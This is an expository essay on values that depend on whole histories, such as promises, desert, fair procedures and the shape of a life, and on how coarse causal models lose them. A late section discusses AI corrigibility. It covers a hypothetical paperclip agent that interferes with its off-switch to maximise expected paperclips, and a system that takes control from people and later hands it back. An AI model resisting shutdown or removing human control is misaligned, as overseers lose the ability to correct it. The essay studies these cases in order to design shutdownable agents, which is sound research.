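# History-dependent and process values under temporal causal abstraction

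## Values over whole histories and causal models at two time scales

Some values concern how things come about as well as how they turn out. People care whether a debtor kept a promise, whether a prizewinner earned the prize, whether a court followed a fair procedure, and whether a life makes a good story. Applying these values requires some knowledge of the past. Causal models, ledgers and summaries usually condense the past by merging days into months, keeping only closing balances, or treating a long course of action as a single step. The condensed version can be excellent for prediction and still omit facts needed to apply these values.

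Suppose Ana lends Ben €100, and Ben promises to pay it back by Friday. In one history, Ben hands over the €100 on Friday. In the other, he has the money on Friday but decides to keep it and says nothing. The next week the notes fall out of his coat on the stairs, and Ana picks them up without knowing whose they are. In both histories, Ana has the €100 at the end of the month and Ben doesn't.

Any function that scores these histories only by their closing balances must give them the same score, because the balances are identical. A function could tell the histories apart if the description of the end state included a present record of the past, such as Ana's memory of the missed Friday or a signed receipt. But most descriptions of end states leave such records out, and Ben broke the promise even if everybody later forgets it.

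A history h is the full ordered sequence of states and actions over the period considered, T is the number of steps in it, and V(h) is its value. For the promise, V(h) = 1 if Ben pays by Friday and V(h) = 0 if he doesn't. This is a process value because it can differ between two histories with the same end state. Ana may also care about the money, but V covers only the promise.

### Causal models indexed by time

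A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its causes and random noise. In a time-indexed model, each variable refers to a specific time. In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) writes each variable at time t as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, and requires those causes to occur strictly before t. The function stays the same at every time step.

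The repayment needs only three dated variables, each equal to 0 or 1:

- R, on Friday: Ben repays. R = 1 with probability 0.6.
- L, the next week: Ana finds the notes. If R = 1 there is nothing to find and L = 0. If R = 0, then L = 1 with probability 0.5.
- B, at the end of the month: Ana has the money. B = 1 if R = 1 or L = 1, and otherwise B = 0.

The probabilities are arbitrary, and generous to luck, to keep the sums easy. Left alone, the model produces three histories.

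| History | R | L | B | Probability | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben repays | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ben defaults, Ana is lucky | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ben defaults, no luck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing its usual equation. For example, a standing order at Ben's bank might set R to 1, which is written do(R = 1). The other equations stay the same and determine the later variables. Under do(R = 0), the rest depends on chance, and Ana ends the month with the money half the time.

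An abstraction map, τ, sends each detailed history to its coarser description. If a ledger keeps only the closing balance, τ(h) is B. Other maps combine days into weeks, or send a whole trajectory to the level at which it settles. Beretta suggests that ordinary causal models, which have no time index, result from a map of this last kind. On this hypothesis, a static model is "a compression protocol for representing a dynamical model" that keeps the equilibrium and discards all timing information. If this is right, much everyday causal modelling starts from a description that contains no history.

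### When a coarser causal model is exact

People use causal models to work out what would happen if they acted, so a coarse model has to get interventions right. That takes a second map. While τ translates histories, its companion ω translates interventions: it sends each detailed intervention that the modeller permits to a coarse one. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, used the pair to define when two models of one system agree. Write P for the distribution over detailed histories and Q for the distribution over coarse descriptions. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if some ω reaches every permitted coarse intervention, preserves the order of interventions (explained below), and satisfies

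τ( P( · | do(i) ) ) = Q( · | do(ω(i)) )

for every permitted detailed intervention i. Applying τ to a distribution means adding up the probabilities of all the histories that share a coarse description. In the table, the two histories with B = 1 add up to 0.8. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain the formula as two routes to the same place. One can intervene in the detailed model and then coarsen the result, or coarsen the intervention and carry it out in the coarse model, and the distributions must agree.

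The closing-balance model can pass this test. Its only equation makes B = 1 with probability 0.8. Suppose the modeller permits four interventions at the detailed level: doing nothing, do(R = 1), do(R = 0, L = 1) and do(R = 0, L = 0). In the third, somebody stops the repayment and plants the notes on the stairs. Let ω map doing nothing to doing nothing, both do(R = 1) and do(R = 0, L = 1) to do(B = 1), and do(R = 0, L = 0) to do(B = 0). The two models then give the same distribution over B in all four cases.

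If do(R = 0) is also allowed on its own, the model is no longer exact, even though its equations haven't changed. This intervention makes B a coin flip, and no coarse intervention does the same, since do(B = 1) and do(B = 0) fix B and doing nothing gives a probability of 0.8. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their own examples, including a theorem for time series that settle to an equilibrium, would also fail if they allowed more interventions. Calling a coarse model "causally correct" therefore means little without a list of the interventions it has to cover.

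The condition on order matters a good deal for histories. One intervention comes before another if the later one sets the same variables to the same values and possibly sets more. In Rubenstein and colleagues' example of a room with two light bulbs, removing one bulb comes before removing both, because a person can take out the first and then the second without undoing anything. ω has to preserve this order. Rubenstein and colleagues give two examples of what happens if it doesn't, both with a coarse model that replaces two variables, X₁ and X₂, with their sum.

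In one example X₂ always cancels X₁, so their sum is 0 unless someone intervenes. Without the order condition, ω may map "do nothing" to the coarse intervention "set the sum to 0", and "set X₂ to 0" to the coarse "do nothing". All the distributions agree, but the untouched system counts as a manipulated one.

Requiring that doing nothing always correspond to doing nothing isn't enough to fix this, as their other example shows. Here X₁ is always 1 and X₂ varies. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second action builds on the first in the detailed model, but their counterparts in the coarse model contradict each other, since the sum can't be held at both 1 and 0. People act in sequence, so a model is a poor guide to planning if it makes a later step appear to cancel an earlier one that it actually builds on.

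Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call the 2017 definition perhaps the first and weakest notion of abstraction in the literature. They leave out the order condition and suggest that a stronger one may be more natural, under which performing two interventions in succession corresponds to performing their coarse counterparts in succession. Beckers and Halpern object that the definition is too permissive. If the only permitted intervention is doing nothing, and each of two models has a single outcome with probability 1, then each is an exact transformation of the other, however unrelated they are. Their remedies include computing ω from τ, so that nobody can choose ω for convenience, and requiring τ to reach every coarse state.

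Those stricter rules do not solve the problem with the promise. Under them, the detailed interventions in the repayment case must set B along with its causes, as in do(R = 1, B = 1) and do(R = 0, L = 1, B = 1). Both still map to do(B = 1).

### Total cholesterol, an invalid merger

The standard example of a merger that fails is total cholesterol. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagined researchers who measure it without knowing that it combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In their hypothetical numbers, a "medium" total carries a 0.8 probability of heart disease when LDL is high and HDL is low, but only 0.1 when LDL is low and HDL is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on heart disease. A randomised trial would still produce a single estimate, but it would depend on which diet or drug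 the trial used, and nothing in the trial would reveal that dependence.

Rubenstein and colleagues report that real diet experiments did conflict in this way, with some finding that higher total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease and others that it raised it. They trace the conflict to an invalid transformation, in which τ replaces LDL and HDL with their sum. Both ways of reaching a medium total fix the total without setting heart disease, so the only coarse intervention that could match either of them is do(total = medium). That intervention has one distribution for heart disease, which cannot give both 0.8 and 0.1. Changing ω or improving the equation that links the total to the disease does not help. The transformation violates the requirement that two detailed values may share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects, which *Causal Abstraction Inference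 under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls the abstract invariance condition.

The biology behind the example is less certain than it once seemed. Kypreos, Gafencu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmet Cardiovascular Risk Beyond LDL-C*, review many drugs that raised HDL cholesterol substantially without a corresponding fall in cardiovascular events. But a genetic analysis, *Biomedical consequences of elevated cholesterol-containing lipoproteins and apolipoproteins*, links higher HDL cholesterol to lower risk, with an odds ratio for coronary heart disease of 0.75 per standard deviation increase. The argument holds either way, because it requires only that the two parts differ in their effect on the disease.

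Spirtes and Scheines also tried the example with different numbers, in which both routes to a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. With these numbers, the merger does no harm to anyone asking about heart disease, but it still misleads anyone asking about another illness in their model, which depends on HDL alone and has a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. So whether a merger is good depends on what someone wants to find out afterwards, which may include whether Ben kept the promise.

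### Fibres, and the question about value

The fibre over a coarse description is the set of detailed histories that τ sends to it, though only histories that can occur under some permitted intervention need to count. In the repayment case, the fibre over B = 1 contains two histories, one where Ben repays and one where Ana is lucky, and the fibre over B = 0 contains one.

A value V survives the coarsening if someone who has only τ(h) can still work out V(h). This is possible exactly when V is constant on each fibre. If it is, each coarse description can be assigned the value that its histories share. If two histories in the same fibre have different values, any rule that uses only the coarse description gives both the same answer and is wrong about at least one of them. The same test applies to any shortened model or record. The promise value fails this test when only the closing balance is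 kept, because V is 1 for one of the histories with B = 1 and 0 for the other.

This failure differs from the cholesterol failure because the closing balance lumps together things with the same effects, while total cholesterol lumps together things with different effects. The closing balance can pass a causal test, since €100 pays the same rent whichever way it arrived. Conversely, if a laboratory cares only about the final level of total cholesterol, its value is constant on every fibre even though the model is wrong about heart disease. Causal exactness and the survival of a value therefore need separate checks.

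For mergers that break the invariance condition, Xia and Bareinboim propose reading a coarse value as a distribution over the detailed values behind it, which makes causal inference possible again but adds some randomness. One could average V over the fibre in the same way. Of the 0.8 probability that Ana has the money, 0.6 comes from repayment, so the average is 0.75. This average is useful for estimating how often debtors like Ben keep their word, but Ana can't use it to find out whether Ben kept his. It also holds only if nobody intervenes. Under do(R = 0), Ana got the money by luck in every history that ends with B = 1, so the average drops to 0 even though the closing balance is the same.

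Answering the question for a real model takes several steps, which are best done in order. The first is to state the value as a function V of the whole history, which forces decisions that a phrase like "kept the promise" leaves open, such as whether paying on Saturday counts for anything. The second is to find the least that someone must remember in order to apply V. For Ben, once Friday has passed, that is a single yes or no. The third, which makes sense only after the first two, is to coarsen the model, check that its interventions come out right, and test V on the fibres. If the checks hold only approximately, someone has to bound the error and find out how it grows with T. If the coarse description has lost the information V needs, the repair is to add it back, which in Ana's ledger would mean a yes-or-no column for "repaid by Friday".

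## Stating a value as a function of the whole history

V(h) has to be defined for every history the model can produce, so "Ben kept his promise" is not yet a complete value. It leaves unclear whether Ben kept his promise if Ana tells him on Wednesday to forget about the money, or if his sister pays for him. One way to find such cases is to list the features of the past that could matter and, for each one, look for two histories that reach the same end state by different routes.

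| Feature | Two histories with the same end state |
|---|---|
| Order | A jury hears the evidence and then votes, or votes and then hears the evidence |
| Timing | Ben pays on Friday, or on Saturday |
| Who acted | Ben pays Ana €100, or a stranger does |
| Causation | Ben hands Ana the notes, or they fall out of his coat and she finds them |
| Permission | A neighbour borrows a ladder with the owner's consent, or without it |
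| Alternatives | A guest stays all evening in an unlocked room, or in a locked one |

If the person who holds the value sees no difference between two histories that differ only in one feature, V can ignore that feature. Otherwise the history has to include it. A dated list of actions with the agents' names covers order, timing and who acted. Permission needs an extra entry in the state, such as "the owner has said yes", and a rule about what requires consent. Causation and alternatives are harder to include because they come from the equations of the causal model, and no list of events contains them. A V that depends on them is therefore a function of the history only relative to a particular model.

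Even with a model, the history may not contain enough information to determine a value. Suppose Ana wants to know what Ben's repayment was worth to her, compared with what she would otherwise have had. If he had kept the notes, she would have had an even chance of finding them. But L is always 0 when he repays, so the history doesn't show whether she would have found them. A value that depends on this isn't a function of the history. The modeller can add the hidden chance event to the history as another variable, or use an expected value instead.

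### Promises

Number the days from Monday, when Ben makes the promise, so that the deadline, d, is day 5. Let k be the day on which Ben pays Ana the €100 and f the day on which Ana releases him, with either one infinite if it never happens. For any history that runs past the deadline,

V(h) = 0 if Ben made the promise, k > d and f > d; otherwise V(h) = 1.

| History | k | f | Promise | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
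| Ben pays on Thursday | 4 | ∞ | kept | 1 |
| Ana lets him off on Wednesday, and he pays nothing | ∞ | 3 | released | 1 |
| Ben pays nothing, and Ana lets him off on Sunday | ∞ | 7 | broken | 0 |
| Ben pays on Saturday | 6 | ∞ | broken | 0 |
| On Thursday the notes fall out of his coat, and Ana finds them | ∞ | ∞ | broken | 0 |

The histories in which Ana lets Ben off contain the same events and leave both of them with the same money, differing only in the date she does so. On Sunday Ana can forgive Ben but can no longer release him, because the promise has already been broken. Before the deadline, the promise may be neither kept nor broken, and V has no final value yet. A small automaton with the states "outstanding", "kept", "released" and "broken" can track the promise's status as events arrive.

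The formula gives a history with no promise the same score as one with a kept promise, because if keeping a promise scored higher than never making one, Ben could raise V every morning by promising Ana that he would eat breakfast and then eating it. The natural extension to several promises subtracts one point for each broken promise.

A lender may also count a payment that Ben's sister makes at his request, and may excuse him if a flood closes the bank on Friday. A promise extracted at gunpoint probably shouldn't count as a promise. Each of these cases needs its own clause in V and its own entry in h.

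### Earned desert

A person who deserves a reward deserves it for something, which philosophers call the desert base. V has to compare the reward with the base, so it depends on who did what. Suppose a publisher pays two translators, Dora and Emil, €1 a page for a 300-page book. Let x be what each receives and c the number of pages each has translated. A simple desert value is the total mismatch, with a minus sign:

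V(h) = −( |x_Dora − c_Dora| + |x_Emil − c_Emil| ).

In one history, Dora translates 200 pages and Emil 100, and the publisher pays them €200 and €100. V is 0, the best possible score. In another history, Dora translates 100 pages and Emil 200, but the publisher makes the same payments, so V is −200. Both histories end with the same finished book and bank balances.

This V ignores order, so an advance counts the same as payment on delivery, provided the work gets done. But V depends heavily on what "translated" means. If Emil copies 50 of his pages from Dora's drafts, a count of the pages he delivered overstates his share, so c has to measure what he causally contributed.

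The desert value depends on who produced each page, which is a separate feature of the past from what would have happened otherwise. Measuring causation by how much of the book would be missing without each translator can therefore give the wrong result. If Dora and Emil would each have covered for the other, the book would have been complete if either had been absent, so this measure gives neither of them any credit. The publisher also has to decide whether to count hours of effort as well as pages, since the two measures will reward a slow translator differently.

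### Fair procedures

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result, and V takes a different form in each.

Several people want to divide a cake equally. If the person who cuts it takes the last piece, self-interest will lead them to cut equal slices. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice, because there is an independent standard for the result and a procedure that is sure to meet it. V can be a function of the end state, equal to 1 if the slices are equal and 0 if they aren't. The cutting rule is only a means, and nobody has reason to complain if a machine cuts equal slices instead.

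A criminal trial also has an independent standard, since it should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. Rawls called it imperfect procedural justice because no set of legal rules always achieves this. The accuracy value is 1 if the verdict matches the facts and 0 otherwise. It depends on who committed the offence, which is a fact about the past, but not on how the court behaved. Most people care about the court's behaviour too, and a second function can be 1 if the court heard both sides, admitted only lawful evidence and reached its verdict afterwards, and 0 otherwise. The two values can differ, since a court may convict a guilty man using a confession obtained by torture, or convict an innocent one after a scrupulous trial. Someone who cares about both accuracy and procedure needs both functions and a view about how to trade them off.

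Gambling is Rawls's example of pure procedural justice, where there is no independent standard for a fair outcome. If people make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. Suppose three players start with €100 each and finish with €150, €100 and €50. The sums themselves are neither fair nor unfair. Here V(h) = 1 if every player freely agreed to each bet before the draw, the draw was fair, and the losers paid what they owed. Rawls insisted that the players must actually carry out the procedure, so it isn't enough that fair bets could have led to the same distribution.

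Whether "the draw was fair" is true depends on the chances of each result, not on the results themselves. A loaded die and a fair one can both come up six, four, one. If h records only the throws, the two games may produce the same history, and no function of h can then distinguish them. The history must therefore also record which die the players used. Some other fairness values compare people's shares at regular intervals, and for these V must also specify the interval.

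### Nozick's historical principles

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), applied this kind of reasoning to property. On his entitlement theory, a person's holding is just if they originally acquired it justly or received it by a just transfer from someone who was entitled to it. A further principle covers the correction of past injustices. The theory contrasts with end-state principles, which look only at how things stand. Essential Scholars (2023) illustrates the contrast with a stolen car. If Smith steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones, Jones isn't entitled to it because Smith wasn't.

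A short rule that tracks the car's holder and its entitled owner turns this into a function of the history. At the start Brown is both. Whenever the entitled owner freely gives or sells the car to someone, that person becomes the entitled owner. Nothing else changes the entitled owner, though theft changes the holder. Then V(h) = 1 if the holder at the end is the entitled owner, and 0 otherwise. Jones ends up with the car in both histories, but V = 0 when Smith steals it and gives it to Jones, because Brown is still the entitled owner, and V = 1 when Brown sells it to Smith and Smith gives it to Jones.

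The rule depends on the order of events. If Smith steals the car, gives it to Jones and then buys it from Brown, the rule makes Smith the entitled owner, even though Jones has the car. Someone who thinks the later sale validates the earlier gift would have to change the rule. The rule also leaves out rectification, which Nozick thought would require an estimate of what would have happened without the injustice. Making that estimate means considering alternative histories, which requires the causal model. Like Rawls with the fair bets, Nozick held that a possible just history can't substitute for a real one. A thief isn't entitled to what he stole just because his victims could have given it to him.

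A historical principle can also be patterned, meaning that it requires holdings to vary with something, such as need or merit. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, points out that not all patterned principles are time-slice principles, which assess a distribution at a single moment. For example, the desert value for the translators requires a pattern, €1 a page, but nobody can check that pattern without knowing who did the work. The car rule, by contrast, doesn't require a pattern.

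### Sen's comprehensive outcomes

All these functions score a history, which is in some sense what happens, so it isn't obvious whether they evaluate processes or simply evaluate outcomes in more detail. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished a culmination outcome, which includes only the final result, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process of choice that led to it.

Sen's standard illustration, from *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), is a garden party. A guest would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself. The culmination outcome, the guest in the best chair, is the same either way, but she cares about who made the choice as well as where she sits.

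The available options can matter too. In another of Sen's examples, a diner politely leaves the last apple in the basket and takes nothing, but would have taken that same apple if there had been two. This violates a usual requirement of rational choice, that an option someone picks from a larger set should still be acceptable in a smaller set that contains it. The violation disappears if we count "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as different outcomes. *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach* (Qizilbash, 2021) cites Sen's comparison of a person who is undernourished because she is on hunger strike with one who is starving because she has no food. Their bodies may be in the same condition, but only the hunger striker could have eaten.

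Sen also drew on the *Bhagavad Gita*, where the warrior Arjuna hesitates before a battle he expects his side to win. Many people will die, and Arjuna will have to kill some of them, including people he loves. A count of the dead would leave out the fact that he killed some of them.

Even Sen's close readers have been confused about whether this makes him a consequentialist, someone who judges choices by their outcomes. Qizilbash notes that the economist Kotaro Suzumura placed Sen's approach within consequentialism in one paper and outside it in a later one. According to Qizilbash, under the definition common in social choice theory, the answer depends on which sort of outcome is meant. When writing V, the practical difference is whether it takes the last state or the whole of h as input.

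### Counting the history as part of the outcome

Moral philosophers have turned Sen's broad reading of "outcome" into a general method. Act-consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains how to make this view agree with a rival theory. The consequentialist defines an act's outcome as everything that would be the case if someone performed it, including the act itself, and then ranks the outcomes so that the acts the rival theory forbids come out lower. If the rival theory forbids breaking promises, histories with broken promises rank below those without. Ben can then be a consequentialist and still think it wrong to keep Ana's €100, even if keeping it would make the two of them just as happy overall.

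The promise value is already a function of the whole history, but it covers only one promise. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If V subtracts a point for every broken promise, the history in which Abe breaks his promise scores −1 and the one in which he keeps it scores −2, so he ought to break it. Most people think he shouldn't. The usual solution is to give each person a separate V. Abe's V counts only the promises that Abe breaks, so keeping his promise scores 0 and breaking it scores −1. The rationale, as the encyclopedia reports it, is that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises and so has good reason to prefer the history in which he keeps his.

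If Abe could keep two promises tomorrow by breaking one today, even his private function would favor breaking today's. Someone who thinks that is wrong too has to give Abe a different function for each time at which he acts. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* accordingly describes the method as allowing value to be relative to agents and times. It also mentions that the method can handle an absolute ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Taken literally, that makes two lies no worse than one. The philosopher James Dreier proposed giving a forbidden act lexical priority instead, which means comparing histories by the number of such acts before considering anything else.

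Another objection is that the method gets the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross and E. F. Carritt argued that if a broken promise is bad, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong. On this view, V can give every history the right score and still misrepresent why the scores are right. Some defenders reply that reasons for acting do derive from reasons for preferring outcomes. Others use the method only as a tool. Seth Lazar, for example, puts duties into consequentialist form so that he can apply decision theory to them when the facts are uncertain. Someone who needs V to test a model or a record can do the same, since the test depends only on the scores. The explanation matters more when someone uses V to decide what to do, because the right choice in an unforeseen case will depend on why the promise mattered.

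### Whether a ranking of histories has any content

The ease of this method is also its main embarrassment. If any moral theory can become consequentialist by a suitable choice of ranking, then calling a theory consequentialist seems to say nothing about it. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, answered that the method has limits. He treated the outcome of an act as a whole possible world, and consequentialism as the claim that right acts maximise exactly one complete ranking of worlds, the same for everybody. He proved that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

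- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same set of outcomes, the same ones are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, then y is never right when x is available.

Abe's private ranking fails agent neutrality. Theories with several absolute prohibitions can fail the condition on dilemmas, since a person may be unable to avoid violating one of the prohibitions. Brown's example of a theory that fails dominance counts an outcome as good enough if it contains at least 80% as much well-being as each alternative. When outcomes with 100, 80 and 120 units are available, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced with 60, the cut-off falls to 80. Then 80 is right although 100 is still available, so no single ranking can produce both verdicts.

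Sen's diner fails dominance in the same way if the outcomes are just "apple" and "no apple", but she passes if each outcome includes the contents of the basket. However, if every history records the full set of options at every choice, no history can appear in two different sets of options, and dominance can no longer rule anything out. Brown concedes a similar point about agent neutrality, which constrains nothing if no two people could ever face the same worlds. So a ranking of histories has content only if the histories leave something out. A modeller who adds a detail to h whenever V gives an unwelcome result will never find V wrong, and will learn nothing from it.

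The same problem has become prominent in debates about artificial agents. People often argue that a very capable agent will avoid inconsistent choices, that consistent choices maximise expected utility, and that utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objected that every possible agent maximises some utility function over histories. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after each possible history. For any policy, we can define U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Over T steps the policy scores T points, and any policy that departs from it along the way scores fewer. The construction works for a robot that only twitches, and for one that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Likewise, if Ben keeps Ana's €100, he perfectly maximises the function that gives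 1 to each thing he did.

(The argument needs a fixed T. If one departure from the policy let the robot run for longer, it might collect more points in total. Giving 1 to a whole history only if every action in it follows the policy avoids this.)

Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then a cent to swap back, and so on. If the customer cares about which pizza he ends up with, he is wasting his money. But if he doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to and fro, he is buying cheap entertainment, and his behaviour is sensible. We can't call his choices inconsistent without assuming something about what he values.

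### Simplicity and prior constraints

Shah's argument shows that "Ben maximises some function of histories" is empty. "Ben maximises the promise value" still has content, because it is false whenever Ben could have paid and didn't. That content comes from fixing V before looking at Ben's behaviour, and from limits on what V may be.

One such limit is simplicity. Shah allows that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would probably pursue goals most of the time, since a function that someone has written out must be fairly simple. An arbitrary policy can take far more space to describe. Suppose that at each step an agent takes one of two actions and then sees one of two observations. After t steps there are 4^t possible histories, and specifying such a policy takes one bit for the next action after each history. For T steps that comes to (4^T − 1)/3 bits, which is 349,525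 for ten steps and about 5 × 10^59 for a hundred. The promise rule compares two dates with a deadline, however long the history is. Under any reasonable prior that favours short descriptions, the promise rule is therefore more probable than a table of arbitrary actions, unless the evidence for the table is overwhelming.

But simplicity doesn't exclude everything strange. "Always twitch" is shorter than the promise rule, so the twitching robot passes this test, and only the agents with huge arbitrary tables fail it. Other constraints have to come from the subject matter. V might be allowed to depend only on features the modeller has declared in advance, such as the dates k, f and d. It might have to give the same verdict on the same history in every choice, as Brown's conditions require. Or it might have to match what people already think about cases that weren't used in writing it. The encyclopedia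 describes a procedure of this last sort, in which philosophers adjust their ranking of outcomes and their judgements about acts to fit each other, and sometimes give up a judgement rather than accept an absurd ranking.

Training may partly serve this purpose for an artificial agent, because a process that rewards later results tends to weed out agents that go round in circles. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace accepts Shah's observation but argues that coherence arguments still push agents towards having goals. Her claim is about which agents are likely to exist, so it is compatible with the mathematical fact that every agent maximises something.

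Byrnes wanted to use values that depend on the whole history. His example is an AI system that makes paperclips and also prefers plans that fit the description "the humans will remain in control". No ranking of final states can express this, because a system could take control away from people and hand it back much later. Let c_t be 1 if people could stop the system at step t, and 0 if they couldn't. The end-state value is c_T, and the process value is the smallest of all the c_t. If the sequence is 1, 0, 0, 1, the end-state value is 1 and the process value is 0.

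The formula is short and clearly forbids something, so it passes the tests above. The remaining difficulty is defining c_t, which depends on what would happen if people tried to stop the system, including whether it would talk them out of it. A commenter on Byrnes's post complained that the proposal was too abstract and asked for the value in mathematical form, at least for a toy environment. The request is fair, but c_t is still hard to define mathematically. Byrnes presented his proposal as a sketch and said it was an open question how a system would learn such a concept and what would happen in situations where the concept breaks down.

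### Preferences only between histories of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training artificial agents to have preferences over histories, or trajectories. The agents would have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before somebody shuts the agent down. Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

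No single V can represent such an agent. Let X be a short trajectory, and let Y and Y⁺ be long ones. The agent prefers Y⁺ to Y but has no preference between X and either of them. To represent these preferences, V would have to give X the same score as Y and the same score as Y⁺, but then Y and Y⁺ would also have equal scores. A family of functions, one for each length, represents the agent instead, and their scores can't be compared across lengths.

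Thornley proves that this pattern, together with some other conditions, leads the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can leave its off-switch alone or interfere with it.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Ordinary expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
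| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 19 |
| Interfere with it | 0.1 | 9 | 99 | 90 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips will interfere with the switch. Thornley's agent compares the options length by length and finds that interfering produces one fewer paperclip at each length, so it leaves the switch alone. The agent's behaviour could refute this prediction, whereas Shah's all-purpose function yields no refutable prediction. Thornley and co-authors have trained simple reinforcement learning agents in this way, and report that the method works well in that setting.

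Gaps in an agent's preferences can expose it, like the pizza customer, to a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers call that irrational because they think a preference between options shouldn't depend on what happened in the past. Thornley replies that it hardly matters whether the agent is irrational in this sense, so long as engineers can build it. The claim that preferences shouldn't depend on the past is also hard to reconcile with promises. Whether Ben should hand over €100 on Friday depends on what he said on Monday, unless the description of Friday's options includes Monday's promise, which makes the past part of the outcome again.

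## Deciding whether the order of events matters in itself

The simplest way to score a long history is to score each period separately and add up the results. Let w_t be how well things go for someone in period t, judged on that period alone. The additive value is then

V(h) = w_1 + w_2 + … + w_T.

A sum is the same in any order, so a record-keeper can add each score to a running total and discard the score. Nobody would assess a trial this way, since the jury has to hear the evidence before it votes. It's less obvious whether order matters in itself for a career, a marriage or a whole life. Franz Brentano held in the nineteenth century that a life that improves is better than one that declines, and Raibley's *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* lists several later philosophers who gave order some weight of its own.

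### Two lives with the same total

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with bliss and early triumphs and declines through a disastrous middle age into a miserable old age. Every moment in one life has a counterpart in the other at which the person is equally well off, so momentary well-being adds up to the same total in both. He thinks most people would still call the first life better.

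Larry Temkin gave a numerical example of a similar pair, dividing each life into five twenty-year periods. Levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 add up to 250, and so do the same levels in reverse. If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, its total would be 252, making it the better life on an additive view.

Velleman rejects Michael Slote's view that goods count for more when they come late in life. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success, in either his thirties or his fifties, and telling him nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent. He would have a strong preference only once he learned that the early success would come just before a collapse, while the late success would complete a slow climb. On this account, an event matters because of its meaning in the story of a life, and later events can change what earlier ones meant.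 The politician's years of obscurity were a good investment if they end in an election victory, but superfluous if they end because he wins the lottery and retires.

The clearest case compares two lives. In one, ten years of quarrels lead to happiness with the same person as the relationship matures. In the other, they end in divorce, and an equally happy second marriage follows at once. The person is equally well off at every moment, and the bad years come first in both lives. But the bad years become the foundation of the later happiness only in the first life, and in the second they are wasted. Velleman thinks later happiness changes what the quarrels contribute to the life as a whole, not how miserable they were at the time. He concludes that we can't calculate the value of a life from amounts of momentary well-being, even if we take their order into account.

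### A rising line or a good story

Since both marriages follow the same upward path, a preference for rising lives can't explain a preference between them. In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) goes further and argues that an upward slope has no value of its own, but is usually a sign of something else that matters, such as success in a long-term project. His opponents include Slote and Joshua Glasgow, who holds that losing well-being is bad in itself.

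Dorsey compares two weekends. In the first, someone watches football with a friend on Friday, drinks too much, feels awful on Saturday and only slightly better on Sunday. In the second, he starts Friday with a hangover from the night before and watches football on Sunday. If slope matters in itself, the second weekend is better, which Dorsey finds implausible. He finds it equally implausible that order matters for two people who spend their whole lives attached to machines that produce bare sensory pleasure, one slowly increasing it and the other slowly decreasing it. He also compares Jack McKeon, a baseball manager who won the World Series in his seventies, with John Riggins, an American football player whose career peaked at 33. McKeon's life probably got better over time and Riggins's probably got worse, but that seems no reason to prefer McKeon's.

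These are appeals to intuition, and Glasgow simply accepts that the improving weekend is better. His own example compares a year that goes from loneliness and unemployment to love and a good job with the same year in reverse. Luck causes all the changes in both years. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, also prefers the improving year but suspects that readers assume the person wanted love and work all along. The improving year would then contain a success and the reversed year a failure.

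Elizabeth Harman suggested a harder case to Kauppinen. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, another lives through the opposite change, and neither does anything to cause it. The first life still seems preferable. Kauppinen replies that a person's story may become intertwined with that of a group he identifies with, though he calls this speculative. Harman's case is perhaps the best evidence that a life's slope matters to some degree in itself.

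Kauppinen also tries to say what makes a story good for the person living it. He defines the narrative value of an event e as a product:

NV(e) = (contribution of e to the person's goals) × (value of those goals) × (degree to which the person deserves success).

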